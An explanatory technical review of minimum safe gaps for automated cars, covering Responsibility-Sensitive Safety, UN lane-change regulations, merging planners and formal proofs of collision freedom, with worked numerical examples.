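How hard a car can brake varies with conditions. Koopman and colleagues list several, including the road surface, tyre wear, overheated brakes and the load. Gravity also works against the brakes on a downhill slope. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, a value Yang and colleagues use for wet roads, a car can brake at about 3.9 m/s² on the flat but only 3.3 m/s² on a 6% descent, which adds 23 metres to its braking distance from 32 metres per second. Bends also reduce the grip available for braking, because the tyres need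 some of it to turn the car.

The two cars may also have different grip on the same stretch of road. In an example from Koopman and colleagues, the front car brakes on a cleared track through snow while the rear car, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. Other events break the assumptions entirely. For example, if a boulder falls onto the road and the front car hits it, the car stops much faster than any brakes could stop it.

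Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap needed between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with a response time of half a second. It ranges from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has excellent brakes and the front car has very poor grip, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car may stop instantly. Always keeping the longest gap would make a car impractical to use in dry summer weather.

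One proposal is to divide a vehicle's operational design domain, the range of conditions it is built for, into many small regions, each with its own limits. A region might cover speeds of 54 to 56 mph on a fairly flat, dry dual carriageway, and another might cover icy hills. Within each region, the formula gives a gap that is safe for the worst values the region allows. The car switches between regions as conditions change or before they do. In near-freezing weather, for example, it could switch to the limits for an icy region before it reaches a bridge, even if it has detected no ice.

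The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right region. This is easier to manage than a probability for every term of the formula, but the proof doesn't apply if the car is still using the dry-road region when it reaches black ice.

### Reading the road from a camera

Yang and colleagues adjust the gap as conditions change. Every two seconds, a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and answers in text, classifies the road surface, weather and light. The system assigns dry roads a friction coefficient of 0.8, wet roads 0.4 and snow-covered roads 0.2, and this coefficient limits the car's assumed braking. Poor visibility adds a further margin.

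With the speeds, response time and acceleration of the earlier example, and a front car braking at 8 m/s², the friction limit alone gives a gap of 105 metres on a wet road and 236 metres on snow. The front car's braking rate in their formula doesn't depend on the surface. If the same friction limit applied to the front car, the gaps would be only 47 and 63 metres. The longer gaps are hard to defend for two cars on an evenly wet road, but they allow for a front car that has better grip.

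The visibility margin is (d_0 + τv)(1 − o)^α, where d_0 and τ set its full size, v is the car's speed and o runs from 0 for no visibility to 1 for perfect visibility. Yang and colleagues limit the exponent α to at most 1, so a moderate loss of visibility adds a lot to the gap. If α is 0.5, for example, losing a quarter of the visibility adds half of the full margin. They write that a moderate loss adds only a little, but an exponent above 1 would match that description.

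In simulation, a lead car braked to a stop on dry, wet and snowy roads. The adaptive controller completed all 54 runs. The same controller with its parameters fixed for a dry road in good visibility completed 81.5% of them, and only half of the runs on snow. This is good evidence for adapting to friction, but little evidence about how long the gap must be, because the fixed gap was nearly always long enough for the car to stop. Most of the failures happened because the car braked and steered harder than the snow allowed and left its lane.

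The adaptive gap's safety depends on classifying the road surface correctly. After extra training, the model did so in 99.4% of test images, all from the same simulator as the training images. If it classified snow as a wet road, the required gap in the example would fall from 236 metres to 105.

*SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how traffic will move, infers acceleration and braking limits from the recent paths of surrounding vehicles. These limits are more realistic for ordinary traffic, but a car that has braked gently for the past few seconds may still be able to brake hard. The estimates are therefore a weak basis for b_f, which has to cover the hardest stop.

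### Slow computers and failing brakes

The response time can also change during a drive. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) studies cars that send some of their computing, such as trajectory planning, to a remote server over a wireless link, which makes them slower to react. With braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s² and speeds of 30 m/s, each extra tenth of a second adds between 4 and 5 metres to the gap.

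They add a "guarded" state between safe and dangerous. Suppose the car in the example responds in 0.3 seconds with its own computer and 0.5 seconds with the server, and needs 0.05 seconds to switch back. It may then rely on the server while the gap is at least 79 metres. Between 72 and 79 metres, it may keep using the server but must get its own planner ready. Below 72 metres, it switches back to its own planner and starts the proper response. The car can thus use a slower planner without giving up the guarantee, but can use it less often in dense traffic.

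Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Protected*, consider a car that is about to lose its brakes. Cars have protection mechanisms that shut down a component when, for instance, it gets too hot. If the car can predict that its brakes will shut down, it can brake harder beforehand. A car travelling at 30 m/s takes 7.5 seconds to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². If its brakes will shut down in 5 seconds, it has to brake at 6 m/s². If they will shut down in 3 seconds, it would need 10 m/s², more than the 8 m/s² that the driver behind has allowed for, so it has to look for an evasive manoeuvre.

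If the car predicts a brake failure while its gap is still safe, it slows down early enough to stop in time even if the car ahead begins to brake a moment later. A false alarm delays the car but doesn't make it less safe. A failure the car doesn't predict is more serious, because the car is then keeping a gap that is safe only with the braking it has lost.

### Swerving instead of braking

A driver can sometimes avoid a car that brakes suddenly by steering around it. RSS adds a duty to make an evasive manoeuvre if the other driver doesn't respond properly and the manoeuvre would avoid the collision without causing another. This duty does not shorten the gap the car must keep beforehand.

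In *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving*, De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki calculate how short the gap could be if the rear car relied on swerving into a free lane or onto the shoulder. They replace the rear car's braking distance with the distance it travels along the road before it has moved far enough sideways to clear the front car. The rear car must also have room to brake if the front car swerves, so the minimum gap is the larger of the gaps needed in these two cases. For a range of front-car speeds, swerving reduced the gap by 28–64% when the rear car was travelling at 15 metres per second, and by 65–79% at 20 metres per second.

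These savings depend heavily on how hard the rear car is assumed to brake. De Iaco and colleagues assume that it brakes at only 2 m/s², a comfortable rate, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². With their values, a swerve at 20 m/s takes about 1.5 seconds and roughly 31 metres of road to clear the front car. Stopping from that speed takes 100 metres at 2 m/s², 50 at 4 and 25 at 8. Swerving at this speed therefore needs less room than gentle or moderate braking, but more than an emergency stop.

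Swerving needs less distance than braking at higher speeds, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows roughly in proportion to speed. At 30 metres per second, a swerve takes about 46 metres and an emergency stop 56. Both distances are longer on a slippery road because both manoeuvres depend on tyre grip.

The larger difficulty is that the next lane has to be free when the car ahead brakes. Once another vehicle draws alongside, a car following at the shorter distance can no longer swerve to safety, and its gap is too short for braking alone. It would have to watch the next lane constantly and drop back before another vehicle draws alongside. De Iaco and colleagues prove safety only for pairs of vehicles on a straight road, so their result doesn't cover how a swerve affects traffic in the lane the car enters.

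## When is there room to change lanes?

A car staying in its lane has to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but to change lanes it has to check its distance from three vehicles. It must stay clear of the vehicle ahead in its old lane until it has left that lane, and it needs enough room in the new lane between the car that will be ahead of it (the new leader) and the one that will be behind it (the new follower).

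The gap to the new follower is usually the hardest to secure. The changing car can lengthen a short gap ahead by slowing down, but if the gap behind is short, the new follower has to brake, and that driver may not have noticed the lane change. The new follower is also often the faster car, because many drivers change lanes to overtake a slow vehicle.

### The gap over the whole manoeuvre

*Collision Avoidance Analysis for Lane Changing and Merging* (Jula, Kosmatopoulos and Ioannou, 1999) calculates how far apart the vehicles must be at the start of a lane change to avoid touching during it. The paper adds a fourth neighbour, the vehicle behind in the old lane, which matters if the changing car slows down before it moves across.

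Checking the gap only at the start and end of a lane change can miss a collision. Suppose the car behind in the new lane is 5 m/s faster than the changing car, which accelerates at 1 m/s². The gap shrinks by 12.5 metres over the first five seconds, then returns to its original length over the next five. If the gap was only 10 metres to begin with, the cars collide before it can grow again.

Jula and colleagues first work out when contact is possible. They assume the car's sideways acceleration follows a sine wave, towards the new lane in the first half of the manoeuvre and away from it in the second. From the resulting path, they calculate when a corner of the car crosses the line along the side of each neighbouring vehicle. In their simulations, a car that moves 12 feet (3.7 metres) sideways in five seconds reaches this line for the car ahead in the new lane after 2.8 seconds. Before that,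 the two cars cannot touch, wherever they are along the road. The changing car can touch vehicles in the old lane only until it has moved sideways clear of them.

The minimum initial gap is the most that the distance between the changing car and its new leader will have shrunk at any moment when contact is possible. If the changing car is 5 m/s faster and neither car changes speed, the gap shrinks by 250 metres over the 50 seconds simulated. If the changing car instead slows steadily to the leader's speed over ten seconds, it needs only 25 metres. If the leader is 5 m/s faster, it will pull clear within 2.8 seconds, so the changing car can safely start with its nose up to 14 metres past the leader's rear bumper, although a rule based only on starting positions would forbid this.

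A car without enough room can adjust its speed before it steers. Suppose it is 20 metres behind the new leader and 5 m/s faster, but needs a gap of 25 metres. If it brakes at 1 m/s², it can start to move across after 3.2 seconds, because the gap it needs shrinks faster than the gap it has. At 2 m/s², it can start after 0.9 seconds. However, harder braking is less comfortable and, as Jula and colleagues point out, sends a larger shock wave back through the traffic in the old lane.

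These distances prevent contact but leave no safety margin, and they depend on knowing how every vehicle will move. In the simulations, every vehicle except the one changing lanes holds a constant speed. In real traffic, the follower might speed up or the leader might brake.

### Distance across the road, and blame for a cut-in

RSS replaces known movements with worst-case limits, and it applies them across the road as well as along it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider two cars that drift towards each other at sideways speeds u_1 and u_2. During the response time ρ, each may accelerate sideways at up to a. After that, each must slow its sideways movement at a rate of at least b. A car with sideways speed u therefore moves at most this far towards the other:

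L(u) = uρ + ½aρ² + (u + aρ)² / (2b)

The minimum lateral distance between the sides of the cars is:

d_lat = μ + L(u_1) + L(u_2)

The margin μ allows for the small sideways movements of ordinary driving.

Suppose ρ is 1 second, a is 0.2 m/s², b is 0.8 m/s² and μ is 10 centimetres. Two cars driving straight ahead need 35 centimetres between them. If one moves towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 1.13 metres. Two cars 1.8 metres wide, centred in adjacent lanes 3.5 metres wide, start 1.7 metres apart, so the distance becomes unsafe once the changing car has moved 57 centimetres, when its side is still 28 centimetres short of the lane line.

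Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only if the distances along and across the road are both unsafe. If one unsafe distance were enough, ordinary traffic would constantly count as dangerous, because cars side by side have no distance between them along the road, and cars in the same lane have none across it.

What each driver must do depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the distance along the road, the car behind must brake. If it was the distance across the road, each car must stop moving sideways towards the other, so a car changing lanes must stop moving over.

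This rule determines who is to blame for a cut-in. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s moves in ahead of one travelling at 35 m/s. The RSS distance along the road is 151 metres, using the previous section's cautious values: a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car.

If the first car moves over when it is 160 metres ahead, the distance along the road is still safe when the sideways distance becomes unsafe. Once the gap shrinks to 151 metres, the follower has to respond. If the first car moves over when it is only 60 metres ahead, the distance along the road is already unsafe, so the first car has to stop moving sideways. If it carries on and they collide, the first car is responsible, even though the follower hit it from behind.

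In the second case, the follower still has a duty to evade, so if it had room to brake safely and didn't, it also failed to make the proper response.

### The United Nations criterion

Two United Nations regulations set a numerical limit on how much a lane change may inconvenience the driver behind. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) applies this limit to systems that change lanes after the driver switches on the indicator. *UN Regulation No. 157* applies it to automated lane-keeping systems, which control steering and speed on motorways and similar roads.

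Under Regulation 79, the system must cancel a lane change if the situation is critical. This is the case if an approaching vehicle in the target lane would have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, to keep at least as far away as the changing car travels in one second. The regulation turns this into a formula for the critical distance:

S_critical = (v_rear − v_ACSF) t_B + (v_rear − v_ACSF)² / (2a) + v_ACSF t_G

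Here v_rear is the speed of the approaching vehicle and v_ACSF is the speed of the changing car. The other values are constants: t_B is 0.4 seconds, a is 3 m/s² and t_G is 1 second. With a follower at 35 m/s and a changing car at 30 m/s, the terms are:

- 2 metres, by which the follower closes in before it brakes
- 4.2 metres, by which it closes in while braking from 35 to 30 m/s
- 30 metres, the one-second gap that must remain

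The critical distance is therefore about 36 metres.

The 0.4-second delay in the formula assumes that the following driver has used the warning from the indicator. Few people could notice a lane change and start braking that quickly without it, but the indicator has been on for at least three seconds by the time the manoeuvre officially begins, when the car's front tyre touches the lane marking. Regulation 157 allows 0.4 seconds only if the car has already been moving sideways for at least a second with the full width of the approaching vehicle in view of its sensors. Otherwise the delay is 1.4 seconds, which raises the distance in the example to 41 metres.

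The formula in Regulation 79 also caps v_rear, the speed of the approaching car, at 130 km/h. If a car approaches at 160 km/h while the car changing lanes is travelling at 108 km/h, the formula gives a minimum gap of 39 metres, instead of the 70 metres it would give using the approaching car's true speed.

Regulation 157 has no formula for this, but states the criterion in words with the same 3 m/s² and one second. These are limits for when traffic makes braking necessary, and the system should normally aim not to make the follower brake at all. A separate rule covers followers that are no faster than the changing car, for which the formula doesn't make sense because it squares the difference in speed. For such a follower at 20 m/s, the formula would require 43 metres, while Regulation 157 requires 20, the distance the follower travels in one second.

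United Nations Regulation 157 allows smaller gaps when a lane-keeping system has to stop the car, for example because the driver hasn't taken over. The vehicle behind may have to brake at 3.7 m/s², and the remaining gap may be only half a second if the car moves towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder. With enough advance warning, the distance in the example falls to 18 metres.

### Vehicles the sensors can't detect

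Even when a car's sensors detect nothing behind it, a vehicle may be approaching from beyond their range. Regulation 157 therefore requires the system to assume that there is one just out of range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a car changing lanes at 100 km/h must be able to detect vehicles 81 metres behind it. At 80 km/h it needs 113 metres, because the assumed vehicle would be catching up faster.

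Regulation 79 sets a minimum speed for lane changes, calculated from the sensor's range. The range must be at least 55 metres, and at exactly that range the minimum speed is about 85 km/h. Below the minimum speed, the system may change lanes only if it has detected a vehicle in the target lane and calculated that the situation isn't critical. This can keep the system from changing lanes at low speeds even when the target lane is empty.

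Later amendments have kept the formula. A draft of the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/01* reproduces a later version of Regulation 79 with the same formula and constants. *UN R79* (2021), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, lists an adopted supplement that adds a tolerance factor for critical situations. The same site's *UN R157* (2025) lists an adopted change to Regulation 157 that limits regular lane changes to roads where the system can "assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle".

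### Why one method gives 151 metres and the other 36

The RSS distance in the example is more than four times the United Nations distance. The table shows why by changing the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumptions | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| RSS: the changing car may brake at 8 m/s² | 151 m |
| Same follower, but the changing car holds its speed | 12 m |
| Same again, with a one-second gap left over | 42 m |
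| United Nations: faster response, no acceleration, braking at 3 m/s² | 36 m |

Almost all of the difference comes from whether the car changing lanes might brake. The follower has to slow by only 5 m/s if that car holds its speed, but has to be able to stop if that car might brake to a stop. The other assumptions matter much less, and the United Nations formula even makes the more cautious assumption about the follower's braking, at only 3 m/s².

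The one-second gap gives some protection if the changing car brakes later. Once both cars are at 30 m/s, a 30-metre gap is just enough if the follower responds within a second and brakes as hard as the car ahead. But if the changing car brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it moves in, and the follower behaves as RSS allows, the cars collide after about 2.5 seconds at a closing speed of 21 m/s (75 km/h).

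Regulation 157 reduces this risk by limiting how the car changing lanes may brake. It generally may not brake harder than 2 m/s² during the lane change. If it leaves the driver behind too little headway, it may not increase its braking for at least two seconds afterwards. Both restrictions have exceptions, including one for an imminent collision. A car that moves in close behind another is more likely to need that exception, so the safety of the driver behind depends partly on the gap between the changing car and the car ahead in its new lane.

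The two methods also assign responsibility differently. With these values, a lane change 60 metres ahead of the follower passes the United Nations test but counts as a reckless cut-in under RSS. A regulator could remove most of the conflict by choosing other values. For example, the RSS distance falls to 34 metres if the follower responds in 0.4 seconds without accelerating and both cars brake at 8 m/s².

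### When no gap is long enough

Suppose traffic in the target lane is travelling at 35 m/s with two-second gaps of 70 metres. Under RSS with the cautious values, a 4.5-metre car joining at 30 m/s needs 151 metres behind it and 82 ahead, for a total gap of about 238 metres. Under the United Nations criterion, it needs only 36 metres behind, which leaves 29 metres ahead, slightly less than a second of travel. Drivers who keep to the two-second rule therefore leave too little room for a car that follows RSS, and only a tight gap for one that follows the United Nations criterion.

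In a slow queue, even the shorter distance doesn't fit. At 10 m/s with 12-metre gaps, the new follower needs 10 metres and the car takes up 4.5, for a total of 14.5 metres. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany raised a similar objection to the formula in Regulation 79, arguing that it ignores how vehicles adjust their speed and so requires gaps that don't usually occur in some traffic. Germany proposed letting manufacturers use their own formula if they kept to the same safety principle, but another proposal superseded this one.

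In such traffic, nobody can change lanes until another driver makes room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a careful driver may sometimes affect others, because an automated car that never did so would block traffic. But one of their principles is that drivers must wait for others to give them the right of way and may not take it. An automated car may therefore prompt other drivers to make room, but it may not force its way in.

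Under Regulation 157, the system may switch on the indicator when it expects a space to open shortly, but it must wait to cross until it expects the space to stay clear. The United Nations text of Regulation 79 allows less time, because the system must cancel the lane change if the car hasn't reached the lane marking within five seconds of the driver's signal. In the slow queue, a driver who makes room by going 2 m/s slower needs 6.5 seconds to widen the gap from 12 metres to 25, which is longer than that limit. A later version of Regulation 79, reproduced by the Australian Government, allows up to seven seconds if the driver confirms the lane change with a second action.

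People also ask for room by edging towards the line. RSS permits this if the car moves slowly enough. With the values used earlier, a car moving sideways at 0.1 m/s may come within 48 centimetres of its neighbour, which puts it 37 centimetres over the line. Regulation 79 rules this out by requiring the sideways movement to be continuous, so the car can't move up to the line, wait for a response and then carry on.

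### Planners that merge

*eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) turns the RSS distances into conditions for joining a motorway. If other drivers don't cooperate, the planner assumes that the new follower accelerates as hard as it is allowed to until the merging car is halfway through its lane change, and it requires the full RSS distance between them at that point. For a four-second lane change at the speeds in the example, the follower gains 14 metres by then, so the merging car needs a gap of about 165 metres behind it at the start instead of 151. The planner also checks that the merging car will be far enough behind its new leader when the lane change ends.

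If no gap is long enough, the merging car must stop before the end of its lane and try again. This prevents a collision but makes the next attempt harder. With traffic approaching at 30 m/s, a stationary car needs a gap of 159 metres under RSS and 162 metres under the United Nations formula. The results are close because the two methods differ mainly over the merging car's braking, and a stationary car can't brake any further. In a busy lane, the car may wait a long time for such a gap.

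Lin and colleagues let connected cars negotiate by exchanging their intended paths and speeds. In simulation, their planner shortened the merging distance by 53% and the merging time by 73.5%. They assume that messages arrive after about half a millisecond and that none are lost, so these figures describe favourable conditions.

More recent planners can plan for the follower to brake. The 2025 planner of Engle and colleagues searches over joint plans, including ones in which the merging car moves in and the follower slows down. Such a plan can be a generalized Nash equilibrium even though the follower loses time, because the follower can choose only plans that keep the minimum gap, given the merging car's plan. But a human driver may act on another equilibrium, in which the merging car waits.

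The 2026 planner of Hasanzadeh and colleagues handles a tight gap without relying on a negotiated plan. Its longer gaps are only targets, so a car whose lane is ending can still merge when no gap meets them. The car enters a tight gap only if all its other plans miss the targets by at least as much.

Neither approach makes a human follower yield. A cautious car can signal and match the speed of the target lane, but stay on its own side of the line until its sensors detect that the gap has opened. If the follower refuses to yield, the car loses some time, but it hasn't relied on a prediction that the follower would brake.

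## What has been proved about collisions?

When engineers call an automated car provably safe, they may be making any of three claims:

- The car's current plan contains no collision. No two vehicles break the rules at any time step the plan covers, provided that everyone carries out the plan.
- Safety is an invariant. Vehicles that are a safe distance apart now will stay safe for as long as they follow certain rules and the assumptions hold.
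- The car never causes a collision, though another driver may still hit it.

Suppose a car has stopped at the end of a queue and a lorry approaches from behind without slowing. The car's plan may contain no collision, because its software predicts that the lorry will stop. If the lorry hits the car, the car is not to blame. Only an invariant would have ruled out the collision, and it does not hold here because the lorry driver has broken the assumptions it depends on.

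### Plans without collisions

Fabiani and Grammatico prove two propositions about plans. One of them is that two cars in the same lane stay at least the minimum gap apart, and in the same order, if their plans satisfy both the gap rule and the free-space rule. Because at most half of the free space may disappear in one step, the distance d now and the distance d′ at the next step satisfy:

d′ ≥ d − (d − d_s)/2 = (d + d_s)/2

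If d is at least d_s, so is d′. The published proof assumes a constant gap, but the cars stay in order even if the gap depends on speed, because the right-hand side is always positive and so the rear car can never reach the front one. The planner enforces the gap itself separately at every step.

The result also covers the time between steps for cars that stay in their lane. In the model, speeds are constant during a step, so the distance changes at a steady rate and can't fall below the smaller of its values at the start and end of the step. The proof of the other proposition covers only full lane swaps. Neither proposition guarantees that the cars will find another safe plan when the current one runs out.

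The January 2026 theorem of Käfer and colleagues is about costs, and collisions appear only in its constraints. It assumes that at least one feasible joint plan exists, so it doesn't apply to cars that are already too close to avoid each other.

Their model also moves each car forward at the speed it had at the start of the step, so it overestimates how far a braking car travels. A car that brakes from 24 m/s at 8 m/s² needs 36 metres to stop, but with 0.3-second steps the model gives 39.6 metres, which is 3.6 metres too far. For a follower that brakes at 4 m/s² over the same three seconds, the overestimate is only 1.8 metres, so the real gap is 1.8 metres shorter than the planned one.

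### An invariant for two cars in one lane

To prove that a car that follows RSS will never hit the car ahead in a single lane, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide the drive into stretches and show that each one is free of collisions and leads safely into the next:

1. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe.
2. While the gap is safe, there can be no collision, because the gap has to become unsafe before it can shrink to nothing.
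3. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car makes the proper response. The RSS distance is long enough for this to end without a collision, either with a safe gap or with the rear car stationary.
4. If the rear car has stopped, it waits until the gap is safe, and the argument starts again.

This means the proof only has to cover a single episode of braking, however long the cars drive. It holds only if the front car never reverses and both cars stay within the limits used to calculate the RSS distance, including b_f, b_r and the response time ρ.

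The result also requires b_r to be smaller than b_f. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this condition in their proof but leave it out of the theorem. Hasuo adds it to the theorem and calls it crucial. Without it, the result is false, as Koopman and colleagues found for a car that brakes harder than the lorry ahead.

### Checking the proof by computer

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the single-lane argument with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In their model, the software compares the gap with the RSS distance. If the gap is safe, both cars may choose any acceleration within their limits. Otherwise, the rear car has to brake. The cars then move for at most ρ seconds before the next comparison, and this cycle can repeat any number of times. For the model to apply to a real car, ρ has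 to include the whole delay from one check of the gap until the brakes take effect.

The proof rests on an invariant. The rear car is behind the front car, and it would still be behind if it braked at b_r and the front car braked at b_f until both had stopped:

x_r + v_r²/(2b_r) ≤ x_f + v_f²/(2b_f)

In the earlier example, both cars are travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 103 metres, and the braking rates are 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. If both braked now, the rear car would stop after 112 metres and the front car would stop 159 metres from the rear car's present position, leaving 47 metres to spare. If the rear car instead accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second while the front car brakes fully, it uses up the 47 metres and has to brake at 4 m/s² or harder from then on.

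Strauss and Mitsch also prove that the RSS distance is the shortest that prevents collisions. With any shorter gap, some sequence of permitted actions ends in a collision. Only different assumptions about response time, acceleration or braking rates could therefore shorten the 103 metres.

They prove the same two results for cars heading towards each other in one lane, as when someone drives the wrong way. Both cars then have to brake. With the same values, two cars each travelling at 30 m/s need 318 metres between them.

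Strauss and Mitsch report no flaw in RSS, but they make the condition on the braking rates explicit. Their article has errors in its printed formulas. The distance formula contains ½a instead of ½aρ², which adds an acceleration to a distance. With a response time of 2 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the printed distance is 3 metres too short to prevent a collision. The rule for the front car is missing a minus sign, so as printed it would require a moving front car to accelerate while the rear car brakes. The explanations in words are correct, so these are probably typing errors. But a computer check covers only the formulas in the checked file, so an engineer should copy the formula from there.

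A proof about a model doesn't guarantee that a car's software matches the model. Strauss and Mitsch therefore narrow the model to controllers that make exactly one choice in each situation, and prove that an example of such a controller inherits the safety result. They then translate it into Python using a method they have proved correct, though the proof ignores rounding errors.

For software without such a proof, they derive a monitor that compares the cars' behavior with what the model permits. In one simulation, the rear car's faulty controller kept accelerating for one step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the collision.

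The proof does not cover the sideways part of RSS, which is left for future work. It treats forward and backward driving separately, which is possible because a car has to stop before it can reverse. Sideways movement can change direction without a stop, so the proof doesn't carry over easily.

### Limiting the controls at every instant

A control barrier function turns an invariant into a rule for the accelerator and brakes. The engineer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller may then do anything that satisfies:

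rate of change of h ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant. The closer the car gets to the edge, the more slowly h is allowed to fall, and at the edge it cannot fall at all. So if h starts above zero, it never becomes negative.

A natural choice for h is the spare stopping distance in the invariant above, which was 47 metres in the example. If the front car may be braking at b_f, the condition becomes a limit on the rear car's acceleration:

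a_r ≤ b_r (γh/v_r − 1)

Suppose γ is 1 per second, the rear car travels at 30 m/s and b_r is 4 m/s². With 30 metres to spare, the car may hold its speed. With 15 metres it has to brake at 2 m/s², and with none at 4 m/s². RSS would let the car carry on until the gap became unsafe, then require braking at 4 m/s² once the response time was over. The barrier function starts the braking earlier and increases it gradually.

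A poor choice of h can require harder braking than the car can manage. Suppose an engineer uses the two-second rule, so that h is the distance to the car ahead minus the distance travelled in two seconds. For a car travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres behind one travelling at 10 m/s, h is zero, and the car would have to brake at 10 m/s² to keep h from becoming negative. If its brakes can manage only 8 m/s², no permitted action exists and the guarantee is lost. Using the spare stopping distance as h avoids this problem because it never requires braking harder than b_r.

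The guarantee also assumes that the controller acts continuously. If the front car starts braking at b_f while the rear car holds 30 m/s, h falls by 3 metres every tenth of a second. A controller that updates ten times a second therefore needs about 3 metres of extra room. RSS accounts for this delay in its response time.

### Reservations that never overlap

Hilscher and colleagues prove an invariant for their method of claims and reservations, which is that no two reservations ever overlap. The proof assumes that this is true at the start and then considers everything that can happen next:

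- Time passes, or a car changes its acceleration. Each car has a distance controller that, by assumption, keeps the reservations apart.
- A car makes or withdraws a claim, or gives up its old lane. None of these actions adds reserved space.
- A car turns its claim into a reservation. This could create an overlap, but the car may do it only if the claim overlaps no other car's claim or reservation.

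The argument applies to any two cars that might conflict, so it works for any number of cars. In the version with helper cars, each car's detection range must also be at least as long as the longest reservation any car could need.

The proof is short because all the physics of braking is left to an assumption about the distance controller. Hilscher and colleagues don't prove that a controller satisfying this assumption exists. The RSS rule doesn't satisfy it, because it allows cars to drive too close together. At 30 m/s and 4 m/s², a reservation that covers the car's braking distance is more than 112 metres long, whereas RSS allows a gap of 103 metres. Reservations are longer because they ignore the distance the car ahead needs to stop.

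*Hybrid Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (Linker, 2017; current edition March 2025) rebuilt the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose proof checker. It proves safety for cars with perfect sensors, which can detect the braking distances of all other cars. The same theorem can still be proved for cars with ordinary sensors, which detect only the size of other cars, but it no longer guarantees safety.

Suppose car B has reserved 80 metres of the left lane, and car A wants to move in 50 metres ahead of it. A's sensors detect only B's 4.5-metre body, so A finds no overlap. From B's point of view, the space A wants lies inside B's reservation. Linker proves that a situation can be safe from one car's point of view and unsafe from another's, and labels the theorem "safety-flawed". The corrected rule forbids a lane change if either car detects a conflict. This requires the cars to communicate, but the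 proof does not cover how they do so or what happens if a message is lost.

Linker's conditions also don't restrict when a car gives up its old lane. Hilscher and colleagues' controller keeps both reservations for the longest time a lane change can take. Under Linker's conditions, a car could release its old lane as soon as it had reserved the new one. The reservations would still not overlap, but the car would still be in the old lane, where it no longer had reserved space. An engineer who relies on this theorem has to add the waiting time separately.

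### From two cars to many

Early proofs for automated highways did not handle large numbers of cars well. According to Hilscher and colleagues, the 1998 PATH analysis used induction on the number of cars but gave only an outline of the proof. It also counted low-speed collisions as safe.

*Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) proves that cars do not collide if they all use the same kind of distance controller. The proof starts with two cars in one lane and extends to any number of cars, then to a lane that cars can enter and leave, and finally to any number of lanes. A car may change lanes only if it will be a safe distance from both the car ahead and the car behind in the new lane.

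Within a lane, each car has to consider only the car directly ahead. Suppose car 1 can stop behind car 2, and car 2 behind car 3, even if the car ahead brakes at b_f. If car 2 brakes more gently, at b_r, it stops further along the road but still behind car 3, so car 1 also stops behind car 3. This argument fails if b_r is larger than b_f, because car 2 would then stop sooner when braking at b_r.

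The proof by Loos and colleagues assumes accurate information about the other cars and a limit on the time between control decisions. It treats a lane change as a car disappearing from one lane and appearing in another, so it doesn't cover the seconds when a real car is partly in both.

RSS also starts from rules for pairs of cars. A car must obey the strictest of its acceleration limits, but it may not brake harder than b_f, because the driver behind relies on that limit. If b_r, the minimum braking required of a following car, were 6 m/s² and b_f were 5 m/s², a car could not meet both requirements.

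Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to several lanes. They prove that no collisions occur if every car always makes the proper response and all the lanes follow the same course. They also state that a car's duties towards different neighbours never contradict each other on such a road. They show that these duties can conflict where two routes with different courses overlap, because the car may have to keep to the first route for one neighbour and to the second for another. They therefore add right-of-way rules for merges and junctions.

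Taken literally, however, their definitions can produce a contradiction on a straight road too. Suppose three cars are side by side, with the earlier limits for sideways movement: a response time of 1 second, acceleration of at most 0.2 m/s², braking of at least 0.8 m/s² and a 10-centimetre margin. The middle car is moving left at 0.5 m/s and has come too close to the car on its left. Its response time is over, so it must now slow its sideways movement at 0.8 m/s² or more.

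Meanwhile, the car on the right is following the middle car to the left at 1 m/s, and at this moment the distance between them falls to the unsafe limit of 1.76 metres. This starts a new response time, during which the middle car's sideways acceleration may not exceed 0.2 m/s² in either direction, so it can't obey both rules.

If the middle car obeys the rule for the car on its left, it moves another 16 centimetres to the left before it stops moving sideways. The car on the right may still move 2 metres while it responds. They collide, because the 1.76-metre limit is safe only if the middle car keeps moving away. A simple repair would be to calculate the limit as if the middle car had no sideways speed, which gives 2.2 metres, and not to restrict how quickly that car slows its sideways movement.

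Swerving can create a similar conflict. A car may have braked correctly and still be about to hit the vehicle ahead, because that vehicle has hit something and stopped dead. Steering left would avoid that collision but endanger a car alongside. RSS permits an evasive manoeuvre only if it starts out consistent with the car's duties to everyone else. If no such manoeuvre exists, the car has to keep braking, and the collision may still happen.

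Control barrier functions have the same difficulty. Each neighbour adds a condition, and a controller that can meet every condition separately may be unable to meet them all at once.

### Never causing a collision

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that other drivers may hit an automated car, and aim to guarantee only that the automated car never causes a collision. They also want to show that no collisions would happen if everyone followed the rules, an outcome they call "utopia".

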